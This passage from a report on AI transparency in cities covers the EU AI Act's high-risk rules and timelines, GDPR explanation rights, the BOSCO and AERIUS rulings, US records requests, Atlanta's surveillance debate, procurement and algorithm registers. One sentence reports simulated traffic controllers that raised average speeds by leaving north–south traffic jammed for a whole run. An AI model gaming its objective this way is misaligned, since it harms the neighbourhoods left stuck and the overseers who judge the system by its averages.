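Two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing where it would be disproportionate. Article 12 also requires more detailed records than for traffic signals. The system must be able to log when each search took place, which database it used, which input led to a match and who verified the result. In Miles's case, the New Jersey State Police found no record of a request. The log required in Europe would supply much of the missing information, but it wouldn't have to include the other candidates, whom a defence lawyer might want to investigate.

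Article 86 lets a suspect ask what role a facial recognition match played in their arrest, though national law may restrict the answer, for instance to protect an investigation. Police must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Such an assessment might have helped South Wales Police before the court criticized how it checked for bias.

| System | High-risk? | Duties towards or of the body using it | Explanation for the affected person under Article 86 |
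|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic dashboard | No | Support for staff's AI literacy | None |
| Automatic signals, critical entity | Yes | Instructions, oversight functions, logs, trained staff | None |
| The same signals, another body | No | Support for staff's AI literacy, plus any contract terms | None |
| Police face search | Yes | As for high-risk signals, plus a rights assessment and stricter records | AI's role and the main elements of the decision, unless the law restricts this |

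### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. EU lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

| Type of system | When the main high-risk duties apply |
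|---|---|
| New Annex III system, such as automatic signals or a police face search | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III system already in use, intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other Annex III system already in use | Only after a significant change in its design |
| High-risk system in a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028, with a similar rule for older systems |

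This gives cities an incentive to buy early. A public road agency that puts automatic signals into service in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, or until it significantly changes their design. An agency that puts them into service after 2 December 2027 must comply immediately. A private water company could use an older leak detector indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements.

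Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's recitals equate it with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Adding a new kind of sensor might qualify if it changed how the controller worked. Routine retraining on recent traffic counts is harder to classify, although it could change the timing of every light.

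The start date for Article 86 is also unclear. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in another chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those doesn't apply until December 2027. A suspect who asked for an explanation today could argue that the right already exists, but the police could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The Commission could resolve this in its guidelines, at least for practical purposes.

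### Whether infrastructure should be exempt

There are good reasons to exempt infrastructure from having to explain individual decisions. A grid or water system failure can harm thousands of people at once, and tests, backups and trained operators protect them better than such explanations would. Explanations might also reveal weak points to an attacker. The number of decisions is a practical problem too, since 600 traffic signals could make more than ten million a day.

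Critics can answer that Article 86 already addresses these concerns. It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so almost nobody could demand an explanation of a red light. It also allows EU and national law to restrict explanations, which governments could use to protect sensitive details of the grid. The exemption therefore mainly affects the few residents with serious cases, such as the person on a ventilator. A narrow right to learn why an operator disconnected their district, without sensor locations or line capacities, would reveal little to an attacker.

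The exemption from the rights assessment is harder to defend. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, some controllers improved average speeds by leaving north–south traffic jammed for an entire run. If a city's signals did this to one neighbourhood, an explanation of a single red light wouldn't reveal the pattern. An assessment of which groups the system affects might reveal it before the city switched the signals on. The deployer sends the results of such an assessment to a public authority, so the assessment could identify unfair effects without publicising the network's weak points.

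The main argument against requiring these assessments is cost. A small utility would have to assess systems that may have no obvious effect on anyone's rights, such as pressure sensors. But the Act lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, and a short assessment might be enough for a sensor that affects every household equally. A full assessment seems reasonable for systems that control traffic signals and power cuts, because they affect how delays and losses are distributed among people.

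Infrastructure systems could be registered in the EU database without compromising security, as police face-matching systems are. Those go into a secure, non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. In the meantime, a city can publish a system's purpose and the person responsible for it in its own algorithm register.

### What technical standards leave undefined

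For high-risk systems, the Act leaves the practical details mostly to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they have since published one standard, on providers' quality management, and the others are still in development.

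Providers don't yet have a harmonised standard for what makes a system "sufficiently transparent" under Article 13. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but Article 13 has no equivalent for explanations, even though researchers' tests of explanations can contradict one another. If a vendor's explanation of a leak alarm passes a sufficiency test but fails a comprehensiveness test, neither the Act nor a published standard settles whether it is good enough.

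The same uncertainty applies to the speed and stability of explanations. A standard could require an explanation before an operator has to act, or allow one to be produced afterwards for investigators. It could also limit how much an explanation may change when the input barely changes, which would have been relevant to Tolay's XGBoost model. Different limits would make sense for a grid control room and a traffic department, so setting the same limits for all infrastructure would probably be a mistake.

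The European Commission plans separate guidelines on how providers and deployers can meet the high-risk requirements. Until the guidelines or the standards appear, a city can't assume that a vendor's promise to comply with the Act includes any particular explanation of the system's decisions.

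## Data protection claims, public records and trade secrets

Residents who get no explanation under the AI Act can try older laws. Data protection law covers decisions that use their personal data, administrative law requires public bodies to justify their decisions, and public-records laws let people request documents. Vendors often respond to such requests by claiming the information is a trade secret.

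### Who can ask under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

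A driver held at a red light will rarely have a claim to an explanation under the GDPR. The signal's software controls the light for everyone on that approach, usually using counts that identify nobody, and a short wait isn't a significant effect. A driver who gets an automatic fine for using a bus lane has a stronger claim. But if the police issue the fine, an EU directive on police data may apply instead of the GDPR. That directive also covers most police face matching.

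A household refused an energy benefit is much better placed to make a data protection claim, because the decision uses its own data and costs it money. In Spain, a computer program called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The Spanish data protection agency classed BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22 in November 2024, according to the Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025).

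Article 22 may apply even when an employee makes the final decision, as happens in many cities. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this problem in *Asunto C-634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency whose scores lenders use to judge how likely people are to pay their debts. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organization "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Arroyo Amayuelas (2024), in *El scoring de Schufa*, adds that this can apply even when a human later refuses the credit.

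Suppose a utility's software scores customers on their risk of not paying, and clerks decide who may pay in instalments. If clerks follow the score in 98% of cases, a refused customer can argue that the score is the real decision. The argument is much weaker if clerks examine each file and depart from the score in 30% of cases. The law sets no percentage, and the customer can't easily prove how often clerks follow the score because the utility holds the figures.

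### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settles much of what a person can ask for. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check found her a bad risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

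An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, declined because it considered the information sufficient. CK challenged the city, and the Austrian judges asked the CJEU what information the agency had to give her.

The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency couldn't satisfy this by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also couldn't refuse on the grounds that the calculation was too complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

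The counterfactual for a household refused an energy benefit might be: "With a recorded income of 17,900 euros instead of 18,900, you would have received the discount." The household can check the income figure and challenge it.

The words "actually applied" make an explanation's faithfulness to the original model a legal matter. An explanation based on a surrogate model could give a refused applicant reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. A city can check a counterfactual by changing the input and running the original model again, but a true counterfactual can still leave out something important. If the application would also have succeeded from an address in another district, an explanation that mentions only income hides possible discrimination. The CJEU offers some protection against this by requiring that people can understand which of their data the decision used.

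An expert in the Austrian case wanted CK to receive more information, including the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores calculated with the same rule over about a year. CK could then have tested whether the agency's account was true. The CJEU didn't make these disclosures a minimum requirement, so people may receive an understandable explanation without the means to verify it.

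### When the company claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion.

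This rule stops a vendor from ending a request just by calling the information secret. But the person who asked may still never see it, and the outcome depends on whether the authority or court has someone who can assess a model. The rule also wouldn't have helped South Wales Police get details from their face-matching vendor, because Article 15 covers only people asking about their own data.

Slow litigation is another limit. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision of 2019 and the CJEU's judgment, which still left the Austrian court to decide what the agency had to hand over. A city that kept its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum would have deleted them long before such a case ended, and the vendor might have replaced the model several times.

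### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package meant to cut businesses' compliance costs. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives an overview. The proposed amendments are separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. They would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would let organizations refuse requests that abuse the right of access, for instance by pursuing aims other than data protection.

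The second change could matter more to residents. Someone who requests their data to challenge a benefit refusal has an aim besides data protection, so an organization might call the request abusive. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, mentions Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also reports a trade-union institute's study, which found that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

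EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. That would help households, because under a narrower definition the law might no longer cover some meter readings without names. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) is more critical and describes the governments' position as protecting trade secrets and weakening data protection. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so for now Articles 15 and 22 apply as the CJEU has interpreted them.

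### AERIUS and the duty to publish assumptions

Administrative law can help when a decision involves no personal data or when software only assisted an official. A leading example is a May 2017 Dutch ruling on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen from farms, roads and industry settles on protected nature areas. Dutch authorities used its results when deciding on permits.

The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government, saw a risk that such software would be a black box to the people affected. Someone who can't check the choices, data and assumptions behind a calculation is at a disadvantage when challenging it in court. The judges therefore required the authorities to publish all three fully, in good time and on their own initiative, so a farmer or environmental group wouldn't have to guess which documents existed before asking for them.

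AERIUS uses scientific formulas to calculate how pollution spreads, so the ruling didn't settle what an authority would have to publish about a neural network. The same principle could reasonably cover a network's training data and test results, and a learned controller's reward and discount factor.

The duty applies only to a decision that somebody can challenge, such as a Dutch city's decision to close a street to cars because of a traffic model's forecast. It does not cover an individual traffic signal turning red.

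A 2016 French law gives people more detail about individual decisions. They can ask a public body how an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, what data it used, where the data came from, how the algorithm weighted it, and what operations it performed. The right also covers decisions in which the algorithm only assisted an official, so people don't have to prove that the official relied heavily on it. Knowing the weights would answer most questions about a simple points system but would explain little about a neural network, which is why the CJEU's insistence on intelligible information matters.

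### BOSCO and the code behind a benefit

The longest dispute over a public body's source code concerned BOSCO, a program that determines whether households qualify for an electricity discount. Electricity companies enter an applicant's details, BOSCO checks them against government records, and the company must follow the result. When BOSCO refuses an applicant, it gives no reason unless it could not carry out the check.

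In September 2018, Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, requested the program's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents explaining how it worked. Spain's transparency council granted everything except the code. The ministry then handed over a description of the program's functions and test cases showing how it should treat different applicants.

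Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that in 2019 the foundation revealed errors that kept eligible people from receiving the discount. In court, Civio gave the example of widows whom the program wrongly refused. It also objected that the program asked large families for a form of consent the law didn't require. Civio wanted the code so that it could check for more errors.

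Two lower courts refused access to BOSCO's code, mainly because the state owned the copyright and publication could help attackers. BOSCO connects to tax and social security records and handles information about disability and gender-based violence. A ministry official warned that someone could find unknown flaws in the code and use them to reach those databases before anyone noticed.

The Tribunal Supremo overturned those decisions in September 2025, almost seven years after the request. It reasoned that copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their costs, and that this purpose is much weaker when a public body has built a program for its own duties and doesn't compete in a market.

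The judges noted that disclosing any program's code carries some security risk. If that risk alone justified a refusal, nobody could obtain code under the transparency law. They also accepted that outside experts can find flaws early and that officials may design a program more carefully if they expect scrutiny. Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

The court gave particular weight to the fact that BOSCO decides on a social right without giving reasons, since one programming error can affect thousands of applicants in the same way. It found that a description of the program was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program followed the law.

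The ruling doesn't require the state to publish the code. The judges mentioned safeguards such as a duty of confidentiality, a promise to limit how the code is used, and a ban on passing it on. A report by Madrid's anti-fraud office (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025) calls the judgment especially relevant to disputes over source code.

### Why BOSCO is an easy case

BOSCO applies fixed legal rules that its programmers translated into code, and it doesn't use machine learning. A lawyer and a programmer can therefore compare the code with the law line by line. For example, they would find an error if the code counted a payment as income when the law excludes it.

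That comparison would reveal much less about a learned model, whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights. An expert would also need those weights, example inputs and a way to run the model. Even then, there may be no legal rule to compare the results with, because no law specifies how many seconds of green light a side street should get.

The ruling also depended on facts that don't apply to many city systems. The state owned BOSCO, whereas a vendor that sells its signal controller to many cities has a commercial interest in keeping the software from competitors. The judges considered the security risk limited partly because BOSCO performs a narrow task. A court could reasonably reach a different result for software that controls a power grid, where an attack might cut power to a whole district.

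### Code and one household's refusal

To learn why it was refused the discount, a household would need to see its recorded data as well as the code. Suppose the discount is available to two-person households with an income below 18,000 euros, and the program has refused a couple whose recorded income is 18,900. The code shows the limit but not the couple's recorded income. If they see that figure, they may discover that it includes a one-off payment of 1,200 euros that they had returned. The program followed the law correctly but produced the wrong result because a database was out of date.

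An explanation can also describe a decision accurately without revealing that the code is wrong. If the code wrongly sets the income limit for widows at 17,000 euros, a widow with an income of 17,500 may receive a clear and faithful explanation that her income is too high. She would have to know the law to notice the mistake. A group such as Civio could find it in the code and get it corrected for every widow at once.

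| What somebody wants to know | Program with fixed rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it follows the law in general | The source code and test cases | Results from tests on many cases |
| Why it refused one application | The rule it applied and the data it used | The data it used and a counterfactual, checked on the same version of the model |
| Whether it treats a group unfairly | The rules affecting that group and the refusal figures | Error and refusal rates for each group |

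The GDPR mainly helps with the second question, and public-records laws with the other two. *Slave to the Algorithm?* (Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, 2017) argued that an individual right to an explanation is a poor remedy for many harms, partly because most people want the problem fixed. The widow's case supports this argument, since an explanation would help her only if she recognized the error. But the couple with the outdated income record couldn't correct it without knowing which figure the program had used, so neither right replaces the other.

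### Records requests in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so people who want to know about a city's software often rely on state public-records laws. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested these laws by sending 42 requests to public bodies in 23 states. They asked about six prediction programs used in areas such as policing, pretrial release and child welfare, to learn what policy choices the programs contained, how well they worked and whether they were fair.

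Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm for screening reports of possible child neglect, including the factors and their weights, and substantial detail about how it was developed. Some other bodies had no useful documents, and others cited confidentiality agreements or trade secrets. Some courts answered that records laws did not apply to them.

Brauneis and Goodman concluded that trade-secret claims were often too broad but were not the biggest obstacle. Many public bodies had never recorded what a program was supposed to achieve or how they had checked it, and had not obtained this information from the developer. Public records laws usually don't require officials to create records that don't already exist.

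The study is eight years old and does not seem to have been repeated on the same scale. The programs it examined rated people, crimes or places, not traffic or water networks, so the share of useful answers could be quite different for infrastructure. Records are probably missing there too, since a city can run a signal controller for years without writing down why it chose a particular reward.

### Local surveillance ordinances

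Some American cities have passed ordinances that require officials to create these records before buying surveillance technology. Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco adopted early examples between 2017 and 2019. Typically, a department must describe the technology and its likely effects, propose rules for its use and get the elected council's approval. It must then report regularly on how it uses the technology. Oakland's ordinance also bars the city from signing nondisclosure agreements that conflict with these duties.

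An ordinance of this kind would have filled many of the gaps that Brauneis and Goodman found. However, it covers how a department may use a system in general, not why a camera flagged a particular car. It also applies only to surveillance technology, so a leak detector would normally fall outside it, and a signal controller might too, unless its cameras could identify people or vehicles.

### Atlanta in November 2026

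Atlanta is debating its own rules after building one of the country's largest surveillance networks. *Atlanta City Council members still wary of Atlanta's surveillance tech* (Abusaid, 2026) reports on a council session with the police chief, Darin Schierbaum. *Atlanta City Council committee holds work session on surveillance usage and oversight* (Toone, 2026) attributes the discussion to technical errors and privacy concerns.

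| Part of the network | Size |
|---|---|
| Cameras the police own | Nearly 2,600 |
| Plate readers the police can use | 730, run by three companies |
| Private cameras linked to the police network | More than 28,000 |
| Private cameras whose footage police can request | More than 17,500 |
| People with access to the plate readers | About 2,000 |

Council members asked for a detailed list of the police department's surveillance technology and its cost, but city staff couldn't provide one. If the city doesn't have a complete list of its systems, a resident who files a records request is unlikely to learn how one of them reaches its results.

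The way Atlanta pays for the technology makes this harder. City officials said the city's only plate-reader contract with Flock, one of the three companies, covers the airport. The Atlanta Police Foundation, a private body, funds many of the other plate readers. When a foundation pays, the council may never vote on the purchase, and the city may not hold the documents that a normal tender would produce. In *Cities have power over surveillance technology* (Lawrence, 2026), a former police chief advises cities that want to limit plate readers to start by tracing the funding.

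The chief defended the network by telling the council that it had helped detectives solve more than 60% of the city's homicides in 2026. This may be true, but the figure doesn't show how many of those homicides would have gone unsolved without the network. A case would count whether a plate reader identified an unknown suspect or only confirmed what three witnesses had said. To judge the claim, the council would need a record for each case of what the police searched for, what they found and what they already knew. It would also need to know how often a search led officers to the wrong car.

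Council members disagree about what to do. Liliana Bakhtiari pointed out that the city had installed plate readers for six years without regulations, and suggested she would consider cancelling contracts. Marci Collier Overstreet, the council president, replied that many residents had asked for the cameras. The police have already tightened their policy to deter misuse, after an audit found dozens of questionable searches by officers. The audit was possible because the system recorded who had searched for what, but those records don't show how often the software misreads a plate.

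A good first step would be a complete algorithm register that also names each system's owner and funder. It would not reveal any vendor's trade secrets, and both supporters and critics of the cameras could use it. The council could then require the same information for technology provided by a foundation or a private camera owner.

### The vendors' case for secrecy

EU law treats information as a trade secret if it isn't generally known in its field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A trained model can easily meet this definition. A vendor may have spent years collecting footage and correcting labels, and a competitor that obtained the weights could copy the result almost for free. If selling to one city meant publishing the model, some vendors might charge more or stop bidding for public contracts.

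Vendors can also argue that disclosure could help people evade or attack a system, and that source code wouldn't help most residents. The second argument is largely right for learned models, such as those in the New Jersey face-matching cases.

These arguments justify protecting the weights and the training data, but not everything about a product. A city's purpose in using a system is rarely the vendor's secret. Error rates measured at the city's own junctions are results of a public service, and publishing them wouldn't let a competitor rebuild the model. A vendor with poor results would lose sales, but the buyer and the public have a good reason to know those results. A vendor also weakens its claim to secrecy if it describes the same information in its advertising.

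Cities have several alternatives to publishing code.

| Alternative | What people can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the specification and test cases | What the system should do in typical situations | Whether the software does it in every case |
| Confidential inspection, as in BOSCO | Whether fixed rules match the law | Details that only the inspector may see |
| Review by a court or data protection authority | Whether a secrecy claim is justified | Whatever the judge or authority withholds |
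| Independent tests on the running system | Error rates, including for different groups | Why the model makes those errors |
| A counterfactual for the person affected | What would have changed one decision | How the system treats everyone else |

For most learned systems, independent tests are the best substitute, because they measure what the system does without requiring anyone to interpret its weights. The tester has to choose the cases, because a vendor could leave out rain, darkness and dirty number plates, which would make the system look better than it is. The tester should also publish the software's version number with the results, so that residents can tell whether an update has made the results out of date.

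## Procurement, staff and responsibility inside the city

A city can have its AI system independently tested only if it has the right to do so. Most cities buy their systems from vendors, so that right usually has to be in the contract, along with access to the logs and help in reading them.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, describe how American cities buy AI. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees of seven cities, most of them in IT or innovation departments, and read the purchasing handbooks and contract templates they could get. All seven cities used AI they had acquired from outside, and five couldn't develop their own.

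In a formal purchase, the city publishes its requirements, vendors submit proposals and staff score them. In one city, ten evaluators gave each proposal between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then chose three vendors for a live demonstration. If explanations aren't among the criteria, a vendor earns no points for offering them.

Staff usually judged IT systems on security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other software. They didn't normally ask whether a system would still work on data unlike its training data, because buyers of ordinary software assume that it does what its programmers intended. Kwesiga and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar traffic showed that this is one of the most important questions to ask about a learned signal controller.

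Cities had to sign the contract before they could use the system, and several employees realized only after problems appeared that they should have negotiated different terms.

*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) classifies 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Standard legal text made up 77% of the provisions. Only 5.3% concerned transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties, which is about 200 provisions, or fewer than one per contract on average. Another 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability.

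The percentage is a rough guide, since one strong audit clause can be more useful than ten weak ones. These are also state contracts, and city contracts may differ, though governments often copy each other's terms. In a separate set of more than 600 state AI contracts, over four in five came through a single cooperative purchasing program, in which one state negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can adopt. If that contract lacks an audit clause, dozens of buyers can end up without one.

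### Purchases that bypass review

Cities usually let employees spend up to a set amount without a competitive tender. In some of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied, staff could buy an AI subscription with a government purchasing card without telling anyone. An IT director in one large city said the IT department often couldn't see such purchases until afterwards. Another large city centrally reviewed everything involving a vendor, including donations.

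Donated systems can escape scrutiny for years. The public learned only in 2018 that the New Orleans police had been using predictive policing software donated to the city by its maker, Palantir (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025, *Want Accountable AI in Government?*).

A controller for a whole city's traffic signals would cost more than a spending limit allows, but a trial at one junction or a subscription for analysing camera footage might not. Cities can also acquire AI without a new purchase. Vendors added AI features to software that cities already had under contract, and some refused to let the city switch them off. A traffic department could learn from an update notice that its signal software now includes a learned model.

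Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside the formal tender process. Their interviews with 19 people show that other routes exist and how they work, but measuring the share of purchases made through each route would require purchasing records from a representative sample of cities. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and acknowledge that the sample leans towards large cities. They also didn't interview vendors, who might give different reasons for refusing a request.

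### Logs and updates after signing

Once a system is running, its records may be on the vendor's servers. Three of the 19 employees described vendors that refused to give the city data collected on its own staff or residents. Another city wanted to check whether its gunshot detector still worked, but the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on measuring them, so the staff devised their own measures. One city that couldn't reach its vendor found that the contract allowed only five support calls. A traffic department with the same terms could use up all five while installing a controller and have none left when a driver complained.

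An AI product can change many times during a single contract. Kim and Kesari put the average length of state AI contracts at seven years. If a vendor updated its model every three months, a city would use 28 versions in that time, and the original tender documents may describe only the first.

An update can also solve one problem and create another. Amsterdam tested software that flagged welfare applications for fraud checks. After early tests revealed bias, officials adjusted the training data. In a pilot from June to August 2023, the software wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026). The city dropped the project that November. The city found the new bias because it measured the results again after the change, which a city can't do if the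 vendor updates a model without telling anyone.

### Too few people to interpret the answers

Many cities buy AI because they are short of staff, so they may also lack the staff to explain it. Jieutsa's *The status quo* examines Quebec's municipalities using 77 documents and interviews with 13 local officials: six elected members, two planning directors, three IT or AI managers and two senior administrators. One official called AI "the employee you don't need to hire". Another reported that requests from residents had risen by nearly 400% while the number of employees had not grown in five years.

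Jieutsa identified 172 of Quebec's 1,123 municipalities (about 15%) as AI users. Only about 32 were identified as having advanced tools such as computer vision or predictive models. The true figures could be higher, because informal uses may not appear in the documents. The largest cities tended to develop some tools themselves. Others relied heavily on companies and non-profit organizations to find, choose and install their systems, and sometimes to train staff. An official whose only training came from the vendor may not know what to ask about the product's weaknesses.

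Even a complete answer from a vendor can be useless to a city without the right expertise. A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for performance figures but couldn't tell whether the figures were good. Vendors often tested their products on their own data, so staff couldn't compare one vendor's 95% accuracy with another's 90%.

Many cities also appear to lack basic rules. UN-Habitat's *International guidelines on people-centred smart cities* (2025) reports that 36% of cities worldwide have ethical guidelines for AI and 20% have data protection regulations. These figures don't show whether cities have staff who can apply the rules.

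The cost of oversight is mostly staff time. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight of a high-risk system would cost its user about 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year. If an engineer costs a city 80,000 euros a year, 8,000 euros covers about half a day of work a week. That might be enough to review a monthly report, but not to watch 600 junctions. The Commission made this estimate before the law was final and before anyone had experience of complying with it.

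Oversight is still cheap compared with equipment. In 2026, Helsinki invited bids for traffic-monitoring equipment and related services with an estimated value of 1.41 million euros, according to the EU's tender database, TED (2026). Seven years of oversight at 8,000 euros a year would add about 4% to a purchase of that size. A city could include this sum in the original budget, since a department with money for cameras may not be able to hire someone later to check them.

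None of these interview studies tested whether staff could explain an actual decision. Interviews record what employees remember and believe about their own abilities. To test this, researchers could give traffic engineers the records of 20 real signal changes, ask for the cause of each, and compare their answers with the vendor's reconstruction.

### Data spread across departments

Sometimes the city has the necessary records, but no single department has all of them. Planning Magazine gives the example of a council member who asks why a model recommends investing in the wealthiest neighbourhoods first. The planning agency signed the contract, the public works department has to act on the results, and neither built the model. Public works can't question the vendor directly because it isn't a party to the contract.

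Joyce and Javidroozi (2024), in *Smart city development*, interviewed 14 experts about sharing data between city services such as transport, energy and health care. They describe data protection law as a significant hurdle, along with systems that can't easily exchange data. They drew up a framework to help cities share data lawfully, and six more experts confirmed it was sound. The evidence is informed opinion, and it doesn't show that departments using the framework would exchange records any faster.

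Data protection law may also be a convenient reason to refuse to share information. Interviews can't easily separate cases where the law forbids sharing from cases where officials are merely unsure whether it does. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to collect refused requests and have a lawyer assess each one.

### Fact sheets and contract clauses

The most widely shared American remedies come from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public bodies that the city of San José launched in 2023. Kim and Kesari report that it has more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies. Vendors use the coalition's AI FactSheet to describe a system's training data, testing, performance and updates, and what they have done to make it fair, robust and explainable.

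A completed fact sheet describes the system in general. A city could learn from it that a camera performs badly in fog, but not why the camera raised an alert on a particular morning. General information can still change how a city uses a product. After one vendor disclosed the limits of its autonomous drones, a city changed its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate.

Many fact sheets remain incomplete because vendors often refuse to answer questions, citing intellectual property. Whether the purchase goes ahead then depends on the authority of the person asking. In one city, where AI reviews were compulsory, an IT director rejected a product because the vendor called basic performance figures proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead without the information.

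The coalition also offers a standard contract addendum, which requires vendors to prepare for incidents, correct them, and let the government monitor and audit the system. The addendum is more useful than a fact sheet for explaining a decision, because it can give the city access to evidence after something goes wrong. But most of the cities in the study planned to adopt only selected items, and the addendum has no effect on purchases that bypass contract negotiations. The EU has its own model clauses for different levels of risk, and they too bind a vendor only if the buyer puts them in the contract.

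To explain individual decisions, a city needs more specific terms in its contract. The contract should require the vendor to deliver readable logs within a fixed number of days, announce every update, keep old versions of the model and rerun a disputed decision on request. It should also name the vendor's engineer who will answer questions, with no limit on calls about safety.

San José limits the work by sorting purchases by risk. Its Digital Privacy Office approves low-risk systems quickly, while high-risk ones need an impact assessment, a fact sheet, tests and continued monitoring. The office has no budget line of its own, which makes the model easy to copy, though a city must still find the staff time. Johnson and colleagues found very little research on whether any of these procurement tools help government employees in practice.

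### Registers that describe systems

Algorithm registers give the public some of the same general information. Amsterdam and Helsinki introduced the first city registers in 2020. According to The Batch's *Transparency for smart cities*, entries explain what a system does and how its developers trained it, and name a contact responsible for it. City agencies took part voluntarily at launch, so the registers were incomplete. In *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services*, the City of Helsinki now says its register covers every AI system it uses.

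That claim is hard to check from outside, because a system may be missing from the register only because nobody reported it. MoveTheNeedle.news mentions three current entries, none of which controls infrastructure: a bot for parking and street questions, a rental-housing chatbot and a library assistant.

Nobody seems to have measured how many residents use either register or whether an entry has helped someone challenge a decision. Lavín Barrientos (2024), in *Algorithmic Governance in Local Governments*, studied Amsterdam's register through strategy documents and interviews with officials, the software supplier and outside experts. These sources can show how the city introduced the register, but not whether residents benefited from it.

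A good register also doesn't guarantee prompt answers about individual cases. In May 2026, Finland's deputy ombudsman reprimanded the Helsinki division that runs social, health and rescue services for taking almost five months to process an information request, according to the European Network of Ombudsmen's *City of Helsinki reprimanded for long processing times of information requests* (2026). The case apparently didn't involve AI, but a similar delay could take up most of the six months that the AI Act sets as the minimum for keeping logs.

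Britain has a national version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which public bodies use to publish how and why they use an algorithm. Central government must do this for tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, but councils do not have to. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to take part, and it lets bodies withhold details that could endanger safety, hinder law enforcement or harm commercial interests. Some councils do publish records. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) mentions one from Sutton Council in London for an algorithm that analyses sensor data.

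The standard dates from 2022, but few records were published until publication became compulsory. The collection held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136 records from 73 public bodies. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover tools that departments had overlooked or acquired later, or the tools of associated public bodies.

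Staff who fill in the records have to search through large amounts of information, and they need time and support to do it, according to the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*. Compulsory publication can also produce poor results. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) concludes that many Australian federal bodies' statements on their use of AI were hard to find or contained little of substance, a year after they became mandatory.

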